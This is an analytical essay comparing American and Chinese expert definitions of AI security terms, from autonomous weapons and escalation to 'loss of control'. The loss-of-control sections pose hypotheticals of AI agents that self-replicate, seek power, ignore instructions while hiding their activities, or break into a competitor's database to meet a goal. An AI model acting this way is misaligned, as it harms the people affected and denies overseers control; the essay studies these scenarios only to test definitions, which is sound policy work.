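Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the term Trump chose "an existing term of art". The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Researchers and AI companies still generally use it in roughly this sense, and they usually write it as one word. "Super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same when spoken. The Chinese phrase in the question to the Foreign Ministry, 超级智能, does not distinguish them either, because it is also the Chinese title of Bostrom's book.

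The two senses conflicted almost at once. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a plan by two progressive members of Congress to ban superintelligence as one type of AI. Under the executive order's definition, the same ban would cover nearly all AI. In a message between governments, "we have lost control of a super intelligence" could refer to a system more intelligent than any human or to an ordinary faulty program.

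American usage was still mixed in early December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials had mostly complied, but that the State Department and the Department of Energy used both names, sometimes on the same page. Trump had called people who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the older standard. Giella still quoted the order's original definition, although Kratsios's 60-day period had ended on 28 November.

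On 16 November, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. In the answer that China News Service published, spokesperson Mao Ning called 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) the common property of humanity and did not mention 超级智能 (superintelligence).

### How far the experts' definitions bind leaders

There is no sign that anybody consulted the glossaries when the presidents changed the vocabulary. Stanciuc notes that the order cites only one consultation, the online poll. Neither glossary has an entry for superintelligence. The Chinese one already uses "SI" for swarm intelligence, the ability of many simple units to do a complex task together. A Chinese official who received an American warning about an "SI incident" and looked up "SI" there would find the wrong term.

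The American team had warned that official policy would supersede its definitions, and about two years later policy superseded its name for the whole subject. Trump could rename the technology within a week, but he needed Congress to change the legal definition, which is set by statute. Experts may have more influence over the officials who write detailed procedures, because those officials must decide which systems a rule covers. Even so, the drafters of the order used the statutory definition instead of the Pentagon definition that the experts had selected.

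A parallel glossary can accommodate the new name fairly easily. The American team could add a note that "Super Intelligence", as used in federal documents since September 2026, means roughly what Chinese officials call 人工智能, and the Chinese team would not have to adopt the term. The two governments have long tolerated larger differences between their texts. In the English version of their 1979 communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan, while the Chinese version uses 承认, which often means "recognises".

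## Weapons, escalation and catastrophe: the other security terms compared

The American and Chinese definitions of AI differ mainly on marginal cases. Their definitions of autonomous weapons differ more, because the American experts described a type of machine, while the Chinese experts described which machines states should ban.

### Autonomous weapons

The American entry in Brookings' glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. The definition does not address whether anyone should build such weapons. The Pentagon permits them, subject to its rule on human judgment.

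China's 2022 working paper, which the Tsinghua CISS glossary uses in place of a definition, would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable kind has five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough force to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- **Irreversibility:** nobody can stop it after activation.
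- **Indiscriminate killing:** it carries out lethal tasks regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what humans predicted.

An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must always stay under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war.

A loitering munition shows how the American and Chinese definitions differ. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an army programs one to find enemy radars and select which to hit, but an operator can recall it. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, with or without the recall option, but not an unacceptable weapon under the Chinese one. The table compares it with the same munition without a recall option and with a simple landmine.

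| Characteristic | Munition with recall | Munition without recall | Simple landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | Probably not | Yes, after launch | Yes, after laying |
| Irreversibility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | No |

Under the Chinese text, unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five, because if one were enough, every rifle would be unacceptable simply for being lethal. But on that reading the ban wouldn't cover even landmines, because they don't learn. It would also add very little to international humanitarian law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The words "not be limited to" don't resolve the question, because they could mean either that other characteristics also make a weapon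 unacceptable or that a weapon must have more than these five to be unacceptable.

The munition without a recall button fits neither Chinese category, because it has only three of the five characteristics but doesn't let people intervene whenever they choose. Even the version with a recall button might stop being acceptable if the enemy jams its radio link.

A ban on everything that meets the American definition would cover the two munitions and also the guns that American warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. No navy that depends on such guns is likely to give them up. A ban on the Chinese list would leave all of these weapons in service, and would also miss weapons that don't kill directly, such as an autonomous jammer that blinds a missile-warning satellite. Two diplomats could therefore both say they support a ban on "autonomous weapons"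 while meaning almost entirely different weapons.

The Chinese objection to wider bans is slightly narrower in Chinese than in English. The English text warns against "general prohibitions or restrictions". The Chinese original, also from Tsinghua CISS, uses 笼统地, which suggests lumping different things together in a sweeping measure. It then separates the steps of an attack (observation, orientation, decision and action) and argues that autonomy in some of them need not cause indiscriminate harm. On this view, a drone that only gathers intelligence raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is. The American definition excludes such a drone because it doesn't attack anything.

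Another Chinese military term comes closer to the American one. Kania (2020) found that Chinese military writers refer to "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than to autonomous weapons. The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. An American asking a Chinese officer about loitering munitions would probably do better to ask about AI weapons.

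The entries for "intelligent cluster/swarm systems" match even less closely. The American team describes groups of robots or uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their actions. The Chinese entry first defines an "artificial intelligence cluster" as a collection of computing units under unified control, such as a rack of AI servers, and then describes swarm intelligence in general terms. A report of a malfunctioning "cluster" could therefore refer to either a group of armed drones or a data centre.

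Few diplomats expect a treaty to resolve this soon. According to Yang in the South China Morning Post, Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in a lecture at Tsinghua that "machine warfare is coming" but thought a major global convention unlikely in the short term.

### Human control and the chain of command

The American definition of meaningful human control has three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and its operators' training, must also make effective control possible.

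As the Chinese authors understand it, people confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points in the mission, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes, so that nobody relies entirely on sensors or software.

If an officer receives a list of targets from an AI system and approves each one within 20 seconds, without seeing the evidence, the Chinese condition seems to be met because a human has confirmed every strike. The American condition is not met, because the officer doesn't know enough to judge whether the attacks are lawful.

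The loitering munition gives the opposite result. A commander launches a well-tested weapon, having studied the area and knowing that the only radars there belong to the enemy. This arguably satisfies the American definition, since the commander made an informed decision at launch, but it fails the Chinese one because nobody confirms the target before the strike. Under the same Chinese document, the munition therefore seems to be an acceptable weapon that is not under meaningful human control. This is probably because the rule on acceptable weapons came from China's diplomats and the definition of meaningful human control came from the scholars themselves.

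Sun Chenghao, one of those scholars, has since written about this more carefully in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, where American and Chinese participants in the dialogue reply to a paper by Sisson. Military writers call a human "in the loop" if the machine must wait for approval, "on the loop" if the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the machine acts alone. Sun would require one of the first two for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would let some surveillance and supply systems run alone. The munition with a recall button could pass this test. Sun also notes that in many systems the human's role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight", which is the problem with the officer approving targets every 20 seconds.

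Governments have been wary of the phrase "meaningful human control" because a new term can change what the law requires of them. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI in the Military Domain* (2025) notes that states examined it critically in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. China's defence ministry has used a vaguer phrase. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran by warning against giving algorithms the power of life and death. The headline of the bilingual statement called for "human primacy", in Chinese 由人主导, or "led by people". It would be hard to show that a particular weapon fails that standard. The English headline also used "technological runaway" for 失控, which CISS translates as "loss of control".

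The American team defines the chain of command as a succession of commanding officers from superior to subordinate. The Chinese team similarly defines the "command relationship" as a continuous line of authority from the top of the command structure to the basic combat unit. But the Chinese team adds that this relationship can change with the needs of an operation, and that a new one then replaces it. If an American officer asks which headquarters commands a stray drone, the accurate Chinese answer may therefore depend on whether the drone's unit was on an operation that day.

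A more important difference is whether a machine can hold authority. In the American text, command is the authority to tell someone what to do, and control is the act of telling them. A computer system can exercise control on a commander's behalf, but often doesn't hold that authority itself. In the Chinese entry on the "chain of decision", a step called operation authorisation gives an AI system "specific operational authority" to make decisions within a set scope and under human supervision. The Chinese authors also have the AI system identify the target and confirm that the laws of war permit an attack on it. For the same steps, the American team quotes targeting manuals that don't assign the work to AI.

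Under the Chinese text, a human is still ultimately responsible, so in practice the two armies might use very similar systems. But HCSS warns against using words such as "commander" differently from international criminal law, which holds people responsible. If an AI system with delegated authority attacked a hospital, Chinese lawyers might first look for the officer who granted the authority, while American lawyers might look for the one who should have been exercising it.

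"Decision point" is easier to misinterpret under pressure. The American term refers to a decision still to come, while the Chinese entry describes a commander making one. If an American told a Chinese counterpart "we are at a decision point", meaning there was one last chance for talks, a careless interpreter could say that the Americans had already decided.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

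Of the nine risk terms the teams defined in 2025, only catastrophic and existential risk have numerical thresholds in the American text. The Chinese definitions are in CISS's separate report.

The American team calls an event catastrophic if it would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people, or immediately make at least half of the nation's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. It defines existential risk by the same criteria, applied to the world instead of a nation.

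The 20% thresholds are about 68 million people in the United States (population about 340 million), 280 million in China (about 1.4 billion) and 1.66 billion worldwide (about 8.3 billion). Because the thresholds scale with population, an attack that killed 50 million Americans would not be catastrophic on this test alone, but permanent harm to 80,000 people would be enough in Iceland, which has about 400,000.

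If everyone in China died, the world would lose about 17% of its population, which is below the global threshold for an existential event. If everyone in the United States died too, the figure would be about 21%. The first disaster might still count as existential under the infrastructure test, depending on how one measured half of the world's infrastructure, but the American team gives no method for measuring it.

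The infrastructure test also has no minimum duration. On 28 April 2025, a power failure cut electricity to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal for several hours. It stopped trains and traffic lights and disrupted telephone networks. Arguably, more than half of each country's infrastructure was unusable that afternoon, which would make the failure a catastrophe under the glossary's definition, although most people were safely back to normal the next day. A similar worldwide failure could count as existential even if it lasted only an hour.

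The percentages come from the book on 1960s defence planning by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that decade. McNamara's Pentagon decided that deterring the Soviet Union required enough nuclear weapons to kill about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet surprise attack. The figures were a judgement about how much loss would deter any Soviet leader, not an estimate of how much damage a society could survive.

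Philosophers use "existential risk" for something much worse. In Nick Bostrom's standard definition, an existential risk threatens humanity with extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its future potential. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) similarly describes AI existential safety as preventing harms at least comparable in moral significance to human extinction. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century. A plague that killed the same share of the world's people today would easily pass the American threshold, but it would probably not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because the survivors could rebuild.

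Derek Parfit explained in 1984 why this difference matters to philosophers. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would also prevent all future generations from existing. Most people think the opposite. The glossary has no separate word for a disaster that kills everyone, and puts it in the same class as one that kills a fifth of humanity.

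The American definition can also be narrower than the philosophers'. Suppose an AI system took power permanently but kept everyone healthy and kept the electricity on. Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. It would meet the glossary's definition only if losing the ability to govern ourselves counts as a "permanent harm".

I would not want an official to use the American thresholds without explaining them, because an AI scientist who warns of an "existential risk" almost always means something closer to Bostrom's definition. The thresholds do have an advantage, since two governments could, in principle, check the population figures, whereas nobody can measure humanity's lost potential. Americans also disagree among themselves. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from a Washington think tank, criticized the "categorical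 confusion" in the debate over severe AI hazards.

Chinese experts have a further reason for caution. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) argues that defining AI risk has become a contest in which countries and companies promote accounts that suit their own interests. In the Philippine Daily Inquirer reprint, *AI's greatest risk*, Dong associates "existential risks" with American attention to frontier models, which makes American technology companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Dong still sees this contest as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology.

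The phrase "existential risks" isn't taboo in Beijing. In a reply to Sisson, Xiao Qian of CISS urged the two countries to discuss how to prevent such risks, but did not define them. According to CISS, the two teams also discussed "AI risk stratification", or sorting risks into levels, in February 2026, so they had evidently not yet settled on a threshold for severity.

### Escalation and the out-of-control crisis

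The American team defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold, or provokes a response that crosses one. At least one participant must consider the threshold significant. Escalation is intentional if a state meant it to occur, and unintentional if the state did not mean to cross the threshold or did not expect its action to do so.

Writers on escalation usually divide unintentional escalation into two kinds. In accidental escalation, nobody meant to take the action, as when a faulty missile launches itself. In inadvertent escalation, a government meant to act but didn't realise that its opponent would see the action as crossing a line. The American definition combines the two, although their remedies are different. A government can reduce accidents by testing its weapons better, but it can avoid crossing an unknown line only if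 its opponent explains where the line is.

Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which a military AI system that advises commanders misidentifies civilian ships. Suppose the system labels a fishing boat as hostile, a captain believes it, and the captain's ship opens fire. This is unintentional escalation, because the captain intended to shoot but did not expect to kill civilians. If the other navy then deliberately sinks a warship in revenge, that is intentional escalation. That navy's government may sincerely believe that the first attack was also intentional.

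Chinese military theory may make that belief more likely. According to an article in Lawfare, most Chinese writing on crisis management predates modern AI and assumes that China can control escalation and even benefit from it. An officer who believes that governments can control escalation has less reason to suspect that an opponent's attack was a mistake. Some Chinese defence scholars now disagree with the older theory and expect AI to make conventional conflicts harder to contain and nuclear clashes more probable. The article cautions against treating their academic work as official military guidance.

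The American glossary's longest new term, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", has two alternative definitions. In one, the design or technical failure of an AI-powered military asset starts a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all. A smaller chain reaction hit the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales and share prices collapsed within minutes. A five-second pause imposed by the Chicago futures exchange helped to end the fall, but no similar body could order two opposing armed forces to pause.

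In the other definition, a government uses an AI-powered military asset intentionally, by accident or without proper authority. Governments then have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side is escalating deliberately. This differs from losing control of an AI system, because the crisis is out of control but the AI may be working exactly as its designers intended. The fishing boat case could become such a crisis even though the ship's computer made only one mistake.

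In a more detailed model by Sisson, a Brookings researcher, an AI-powered military crisis begins with a technical failure or a government's use of an AI system. The resulting action has effects such as deaths or damaged equipment, and the harmed country responds. That response can start another round, especially if it also uses AI.

Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure: an error that engineers can identify, one they can't, and a distorted signal from the natural world. The sunlight that set off a false alarm in the Soviet warning system in 1983 would count as a distorted signal. The model also has four kinds of government use, because a government may disrupt or destroy another country's systems, and may do either on purpose or through an accident or unauthorised act.

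The country on the receiving end sees only the action and its effects, so it cannot tell whether the cause was a bad sensor, a rebellious officer or an order from the president. Colin Kahl proposes that the two governments agree on definitions of Sisson's four kinds of use and draw up a common list of ways in which systems fail. This would help them discuss the evidence but would not give them more of it. It would also help to separate accidents from unauthorised acts, which Sisson combines, because an accident calls for engineers, while officers disobeying orders are a much more serious problem.

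In another reply, Sun suggests keeping detailed error logs and regularly reporting cases in which a system's decisions differed sharply from what people expected. These records could help separate model faults from outside causes. Sun also doubts that machine failures alone often cause crises, and thinks misread intentions and deliberate provocations usually contribute.

### Strategic stability and dual-use technology

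The American team defines strategic stability as an "impermanent condition" in which neither actor has a rational incentive to use military force first. This is broader than the usual Cold War meaning because it covers any military force, not just nuclear attack, but it is also narrower because it leaves out the incentive to build more weapons.

That omission would matter to some Chinese scholars. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. They fear that American military AI could damage crisis stability by encouraging pre-emptive nuclear strikes. They also fear it could damage arms-race stability by setting off a race in AI weapons, making the technology harder to control and each side's arsenal harder for the other to assess. Ding and Jiang are not members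 of the CISS team, so their usage is only a rough guide to the Chinese position.

Suppose both countries doubled their spending on AI weapons every year, but each remained sure that starting a war would be disastrous. Their relationship would be stable by the American definition but unstable by Ding and Jiang's. An American official could propose talks on "strategic stability" to discuss only hotlines and nuclear warnings, while the Chinese side expects to discuss limits on American weapons. Ding and Jiang themselves recommend that China strengthen its AI-enabled forces while promoting global rules, which is unlikely to slow the arms race in the meantime.

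The American definition also leaves the word "rational" unclear, because it doesn't specify whether the incentive must be real or can be based on false information. If a faulty AI system wrongly warns a president that enemy missiles are on their way, ordering a strike might be rational given that information. Such false warnings are one of the main reasons to worry about AI in nuclear forces.

"Dual-use technology" is the clearest of the nine terms. The American entry defines it as goods or technologies that have both civil and military applications, or that help to develop or produce military systems. Almost any capable AI model fits this definition. China's Export Control Law of 2020 is broader because it also covers services and anything that helps to increase military potential. Renting computing time in an AI data centre to a foreign company could be a dual-use service under the Chinese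 law, even if the company receives no chips or software.

Kahl explains why such a broad category is hard to regulate. The same AI software can run on civilian and military networks, and an observer usually cannot tell whether a particular drone or satellite contains AI. An inspector would need to look inside the system, which its owner would reasonably regard as spying. Sun raises a similar difficulty with "dual-capable" weapons, which sounds like "dual-use" but refers to missiles, bombers and satellite links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A Chinese computer fault in a dual-use system might stop a factory, while one in a dual-capable system could leave American commanders trying to decide whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead.

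## Loss of control: what the American and Chinese texts say

American experts in the dialogue use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct an AI system. The usual Chinese equivalent, 失控 (shīkòng), can also mean this, but Chinese documents apply it to a single malfunctioning robot and to weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists as well. The two teams' January 2026 definitions overlap only partly, and an event could easily meet the Chinese definition without meeting the American one.

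### The two definitions

The Brookings Institution glossary describes loss of control as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The American experts say this could happen, for example, if the system is misaligned, or if it can deceive people, improve itself and copy itself.

Under the Chinese definition, which the military lawyer Li Qiang wrote for Tsinghua CISS, loss of control occurs if either the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over its operation.

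| Situation | American definition | Chinese definition (English version) |
|---|---|---|
| A system does the wrong thing, but an operator stops it at once | Not met | Met |
| People can watch a system but cannot stop or redirect it | Unclear | Met |
| A system obeys a criminal | Not met | Unclear |
| Nobody can direct or watch a system | Met | Met |

Suppose a warehouse robot stacks boxes in the wrong aisle until a worker presses the stop button. This is a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the robot failed to follow its intended objective, but not under the American one, because the worker could direct the robot the whole time. AI systems make mistakes like this constantly, so if officials applied the Chinese wording literally, they would have thousands of losses of control to report every day.

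Li's original Chinese is a little narrower than the English translation. The Chinese uses 不能 ("cannot"), while the English "fails to" also covers a single lapse. A reader of the Chinese could reasonably argue that the wording doesn't apply because the robot was still able to follow its objective and had merely made a mistake.

The Chinese text is clearer about people who can watch a system but can't intervene. Under its definition, people need both effective oversight and effective intervention to stay in control, so an engineer who gets an alert an hour after the damage doesn't have control either. The American definition uses the phrase "unable to direct or oversee", which in ordinary English means unable to do either. If reading the system's logs counts as overseeing it, engineers who can only watch have not lost control under this definition. The American experts probably didn't intend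 this, and could fix it by writing "unable to direct it, or unable to oversee it".

Neither definition specifies which humans it means. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, its developer can no longer direct it, but the thieves can. This isn't loss of control under the American definition, because humans are still directing the system. Under the Chinese definition, it depends on whether the "human-intended objectives" are the developer's or the thieves'.

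The American list of causes begins with "including", so the causes it names are only examples. A storm that cut the radio link to an autonomous drone could also cause a loss of control, even if the drone's software worked perfectly. Neither definition requires harm or sets a minimum duration.

### How the Chinese definition came about

Li had no established Chinese definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI to quote, so he or she started from the word's everyday meaning, which can describe a skidding car or an angry crowd. Tsinghua CISS's paper treats 失控 as the opposite of control, so anything short of control counts as loss of control.

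This definition does not allow for partial control. However, a small diagram at the end of the same paper marks "loss of control" and "absolute control" on a scale, and relates the level of control to the level of risk. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has proposed three degrees of loss of control.

Li distinguishes two dimensions of 失控. In the first, the thing itself cannot operate according to established rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose their ability to steer and manage it. A car can go out of control because its steering breaks or because the driver faints. Similarly, an AI agent can pursue the wrong aims while its off switch still works, or work properly after its operators have lost access to it.

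The American definition of loss of control concerns only people's ability to control a system, and misalignment is one way they might lose that ability. Under the Chinese definition, a misaligned system is already out of control, even if an operator could switch it off immediately.

Li mentions "established rules" when describing the two dimensions but leaves them out of the final definition, which therefore may not cover an agent that does what its user wants by forbidden means. Suppose a company tells an agent to find new customers, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to get their names. The agent has broken the rules but arguably achieved the intended objective. A supplementary entry on "behavioral loss of control", which Li took from a white paper on AI agents, comes closer to covering this case because it applies to agents that leave their planned course of behaviour. But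 it also requires "unpredictable physical consequences", which the theft of a customer list does not have.

### The Chinese framework and machine self-awareness

Li turned to the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 for a description of AI escaping human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares this version to an instruction manual and the 2024 original to a declaration.

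The framework is not binding, but it has considerable official weight. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the work. Two bodies under the regulator, one responsible for technical standards and the other for computer emergencies, published the text with help from universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer think it is mainly for a Chinese audience, and that China is likely to turn it into binding standards and regulation faster than the United States would with similar guidance.

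In the passage that Li quotes, an AI system makes a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself and becomes self-aware. It then seeks power and may compete with humanity for control. The 2024 version already contained most of this scenario, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and the 2025 version added the leap.

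Self-awareness is not a useful sign that people have lost control, because scientists have no agreed test for it and a program can escape control without it. In 1988, a student's program, which nobody thinks was conscious, copied itself across the early internet far faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of computers. Li includes the passage on self-awareness only for reference and leaves the idea out of the definition. The American experts don't mention self-awareness, but their list of causes and the Chinese scenario both include self-replication.

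The framework also contains practical measures that would have suited Li's definition well. Sheehan and Singer point to "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and to the principle that humans should keep the final decision. Li's list leaves out the emergency switches but includes regular testing by developers and "safety guardrails" that filter a model's inputs and outputs. Those filters can stop a chatbot from giving a dangerous answer, but would do little to help an operator stop an agent that is already running.

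"Human control" may also have a political meaning in Beijing. Sheehan and Singer write that the framework reflects a fear that AI could escape human control and therefore Communist Party control.

### When 失控 means that knowledge has spread

Another supplementary entry in the Tsinghua CISS paper, which Li took from Framework 2.0, is headed "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". It has little to do with machines escaping human control.

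Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, some of which explains the basic science behind these weapons. Many models can also look up documents and use them to write an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Terrorists could use such a model to learn how to design, make and use the weapons, and the existing system for keeping the weapons from them would stop working.

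In this scenario, knowledge gets out of control even though the model may do exactly what its user asks. American specialists would normally call this misuse or proliferation. The American definition of loss of control doesn't cover it, because a human is directing the system. Li's general definition covers it only if "human-intended objectives" means the aims of the developer or of society rather than those of the user.

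Some Chinese experts distinguish misuse from loss of control. In an interview published in translation by Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, puts malicious use and misuse in one category and the risk of losing control in another, and calls the risk of losing control the most concerning.

The wording could cause alarm for another reason. If a Chinese official reported a "loss of control" over nuclear weapons knowledge and capabilities, a hurried American reader might think China had lost track of a warhead, when the official might mean that a chatbot had answered physics questions it should have refused.

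### Slips in the English version

The Tsinghua CISS paper is in both Chinese and English, and the English version sometimes changes the meaning.

| Chinese | Published English | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| 如不能有效管控 | "Without insufficient management" | If people cannot control this effectively |
| 失控风险 | "uncontrolled risks" | Risks of losing control |
| 人工智能失控事件 | "incidents where AI loses control" | Incidents in which AI gets out of control |
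| 不排除 | (left out) | One cannot rule out that |
| 开发者定期进行测试 | "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing" | Developers regularly carry out tests |

Taken literally, the phrase "without insufficient management" means that terrorists will learn to build weapons if the management is good enough, which reverses the intended warning. Most readers will notice and correct the mistake.

The other slips are harder to notice. "Uncontrolled risks" appears in a sentence about threats to human survival, where it could refer to any danger that nobody is managing. An English reader searching the paper for "loss of control" would miss one of the most important uses of the term. "AI loses control" is worse. In English, the subject of "loses control" is usually whoever had it, so the phrase could suggest that an AI system had been in charge and people had taken over again. In Chinese, the subject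 of 失控 can be the thing that is out of control, such as a car.

The English text leaves out 不排除 ("can't exclude") and says that AI "may" undergo a leap, which makes the self-awareness scenario sound slightly more likely than it does in Chinese. China Daily kept the qualification in its own translation of the framework.

The English line about testing turns a recommendation into an obligation. The framework does not legally require developers to test their models for loss of control, but an American official who read only the English could conclude that Chinese law does, and might rely on those tests in a crisis.

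Some of these mistakes may come from the framework's official English translation, which Li probably copied. Sheehan and Singer quote phrases about weapons knowledge from that translation, and the phrases match the CISS paper word for word. Chinese officials may therefore be giving foreigners a text with the same errors.

### Controllability and governability

A reader might expect a system to be out of control when it isn't controllable. Neither team's glossary works like that.

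The American experts' definition of controllability includes understanding how a system reaches its decisions. Their separate definition of governability, in the Brookings Institution glossary, comes from the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles. Engineers must design a governable system to do its intended job while being able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

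The warehouse robot behaved badly, but it passed the last part of the governability test because the worker could stop it. A language model that nobody can fully explain isn't controllable in the American sense, but people haven't lost control of it as long as they can still direct it.

The American text doesn't settle a harder case, in which an agent ignores instructions and hides its activities but its developer can still cut the power to the data centre. The definition of loss of control seems to apply, because the developer can't direct or oversee the agent. But the developer can still shut it down, which is the most important part of governability. American experts would have to decide whether cutting the power counts as "directing" the system. Mentioning shutdown in the definition would be simpler.

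Under the Chinese terms, the warehouse robot can be controllable and out of control at the same moment, although Li presents 失控 (out of control) as the opposite of control. The robot is 可控 (controllable) under the Chinese glossary of 2024 because the worker could stop it, provided that somebody is responsible for it. It is also 失控 under the English version of Li's definition because it failed to follow its objective.

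The two Chinese texts also treat responsibility differently. In the 2024 glossary, control requires a responsible human, so an AI system that nobody is responsible for is out of control however well it behaves. The 2025 definition doesn't include responsibility, so the same system could count as under control. The Chinese team has not published a definition that reconciles the two texts.

### Two tests from international law

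Li ends the Tsinghua CISS paper with two legal definitions of control. Courts have used them to decide when a government is responsible for an armed group that isn't formally part of its forces. Li suggests that lawyers could apply the same definitions to AI systems instead of armed groups.

The stricter test is "effective control". In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in question. The looser test is "overall control". Appeal judges at the United Nations (UN) tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used it in 1999 to link the Bosnian Serb army to the government in Belgrade. A state has overall control if it supports a group and helps to organise,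 coordinate or plan its military activity, even without ordering each act. In 2007, the International Court of Justice kept to the stricter test for deciding whether a state is responsible.

Li describes effective control as requiring proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. This is stricter than the court's own rule, under which either instructions or effective control of an operation can establish responsibility.

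The analogy does help distinguish two ways of commanding an AI system. Setting the system's mission and limits without approving each step is somewhat like overall control, while approving every strike is like effective control. Chinese and American military lawyers already know these legal terms.

The analogy works badly as a test for loss of control, though. A company that builds an AI agent, trains it, pays for its computers and plans its tasks would nearly always have overall control. But an agent is useful because nobody orders each of its actions, so under Li's version of effective control, people would lack control of almost everything it does by itself, even when it does what they wanted, such as booking the right flight.

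Courts also apply the legal tests afterwards, to decide whether a government should be held responsible for a group's actions, whereas officials in an emergency need to know whether anyone can stop the system now. A government might have ordered an attack by an AI system that it can no longer recall, or it might easily be able to halt an attack that it never ordered.

A court can punish the members of an armed group even if it finds that no foreign government controlled them, but it can't punish an AI system in the same way. If lawyers decided that a government lacked effective control over its own autonomous weapon, there might be nobody to hold responsible. Existing law avoids this by making a state responsible for the conduct of its own armed forces without any further test of control. I think it would be a mistake to weaken that rule by treating a weapon like an armed group.

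The tests are more useful for private companies. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government network, lawyers would ask whether Washington had directed or controlled the company, and could apply the existing tests without treating the software as a militia. Even then it might be hard to establish who was at fault. Cao (2026) interviewed Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University for *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, an article in the state newspaper Guangming Daily. Shao points out that developers, testers, deployers and users may all be involved, and warns that the victim may be unable to tell a technical accident from deliberate sabotage.

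### How Chinese officials use the word

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who notes that Chinese speakers define loss of control in many different ways. The think tank adds that either government could always find a way to refuse to agree on a definition. Chinese official statements from 2026 support Qian's observation.

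At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, took this as a warning that AI could escape human control. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists on Chinese technology policy, describes it as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But it adds that neither the speech nor other policy signals clearly show that China's leaders worry about misalignment in the way that AI safety researchers do. This caution seems right, because 失控 ("loss of control") can refer to many things.

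Regulators have used the term for more ordinary problems. In May 2026, according to The Straits Times, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning (corrupting the information a system learns from), manipulation of algorithms and weaknesses in computer systems. Listed with these risks, the phrase sounds more like a fault for a security team to fix than a threat to humanity.

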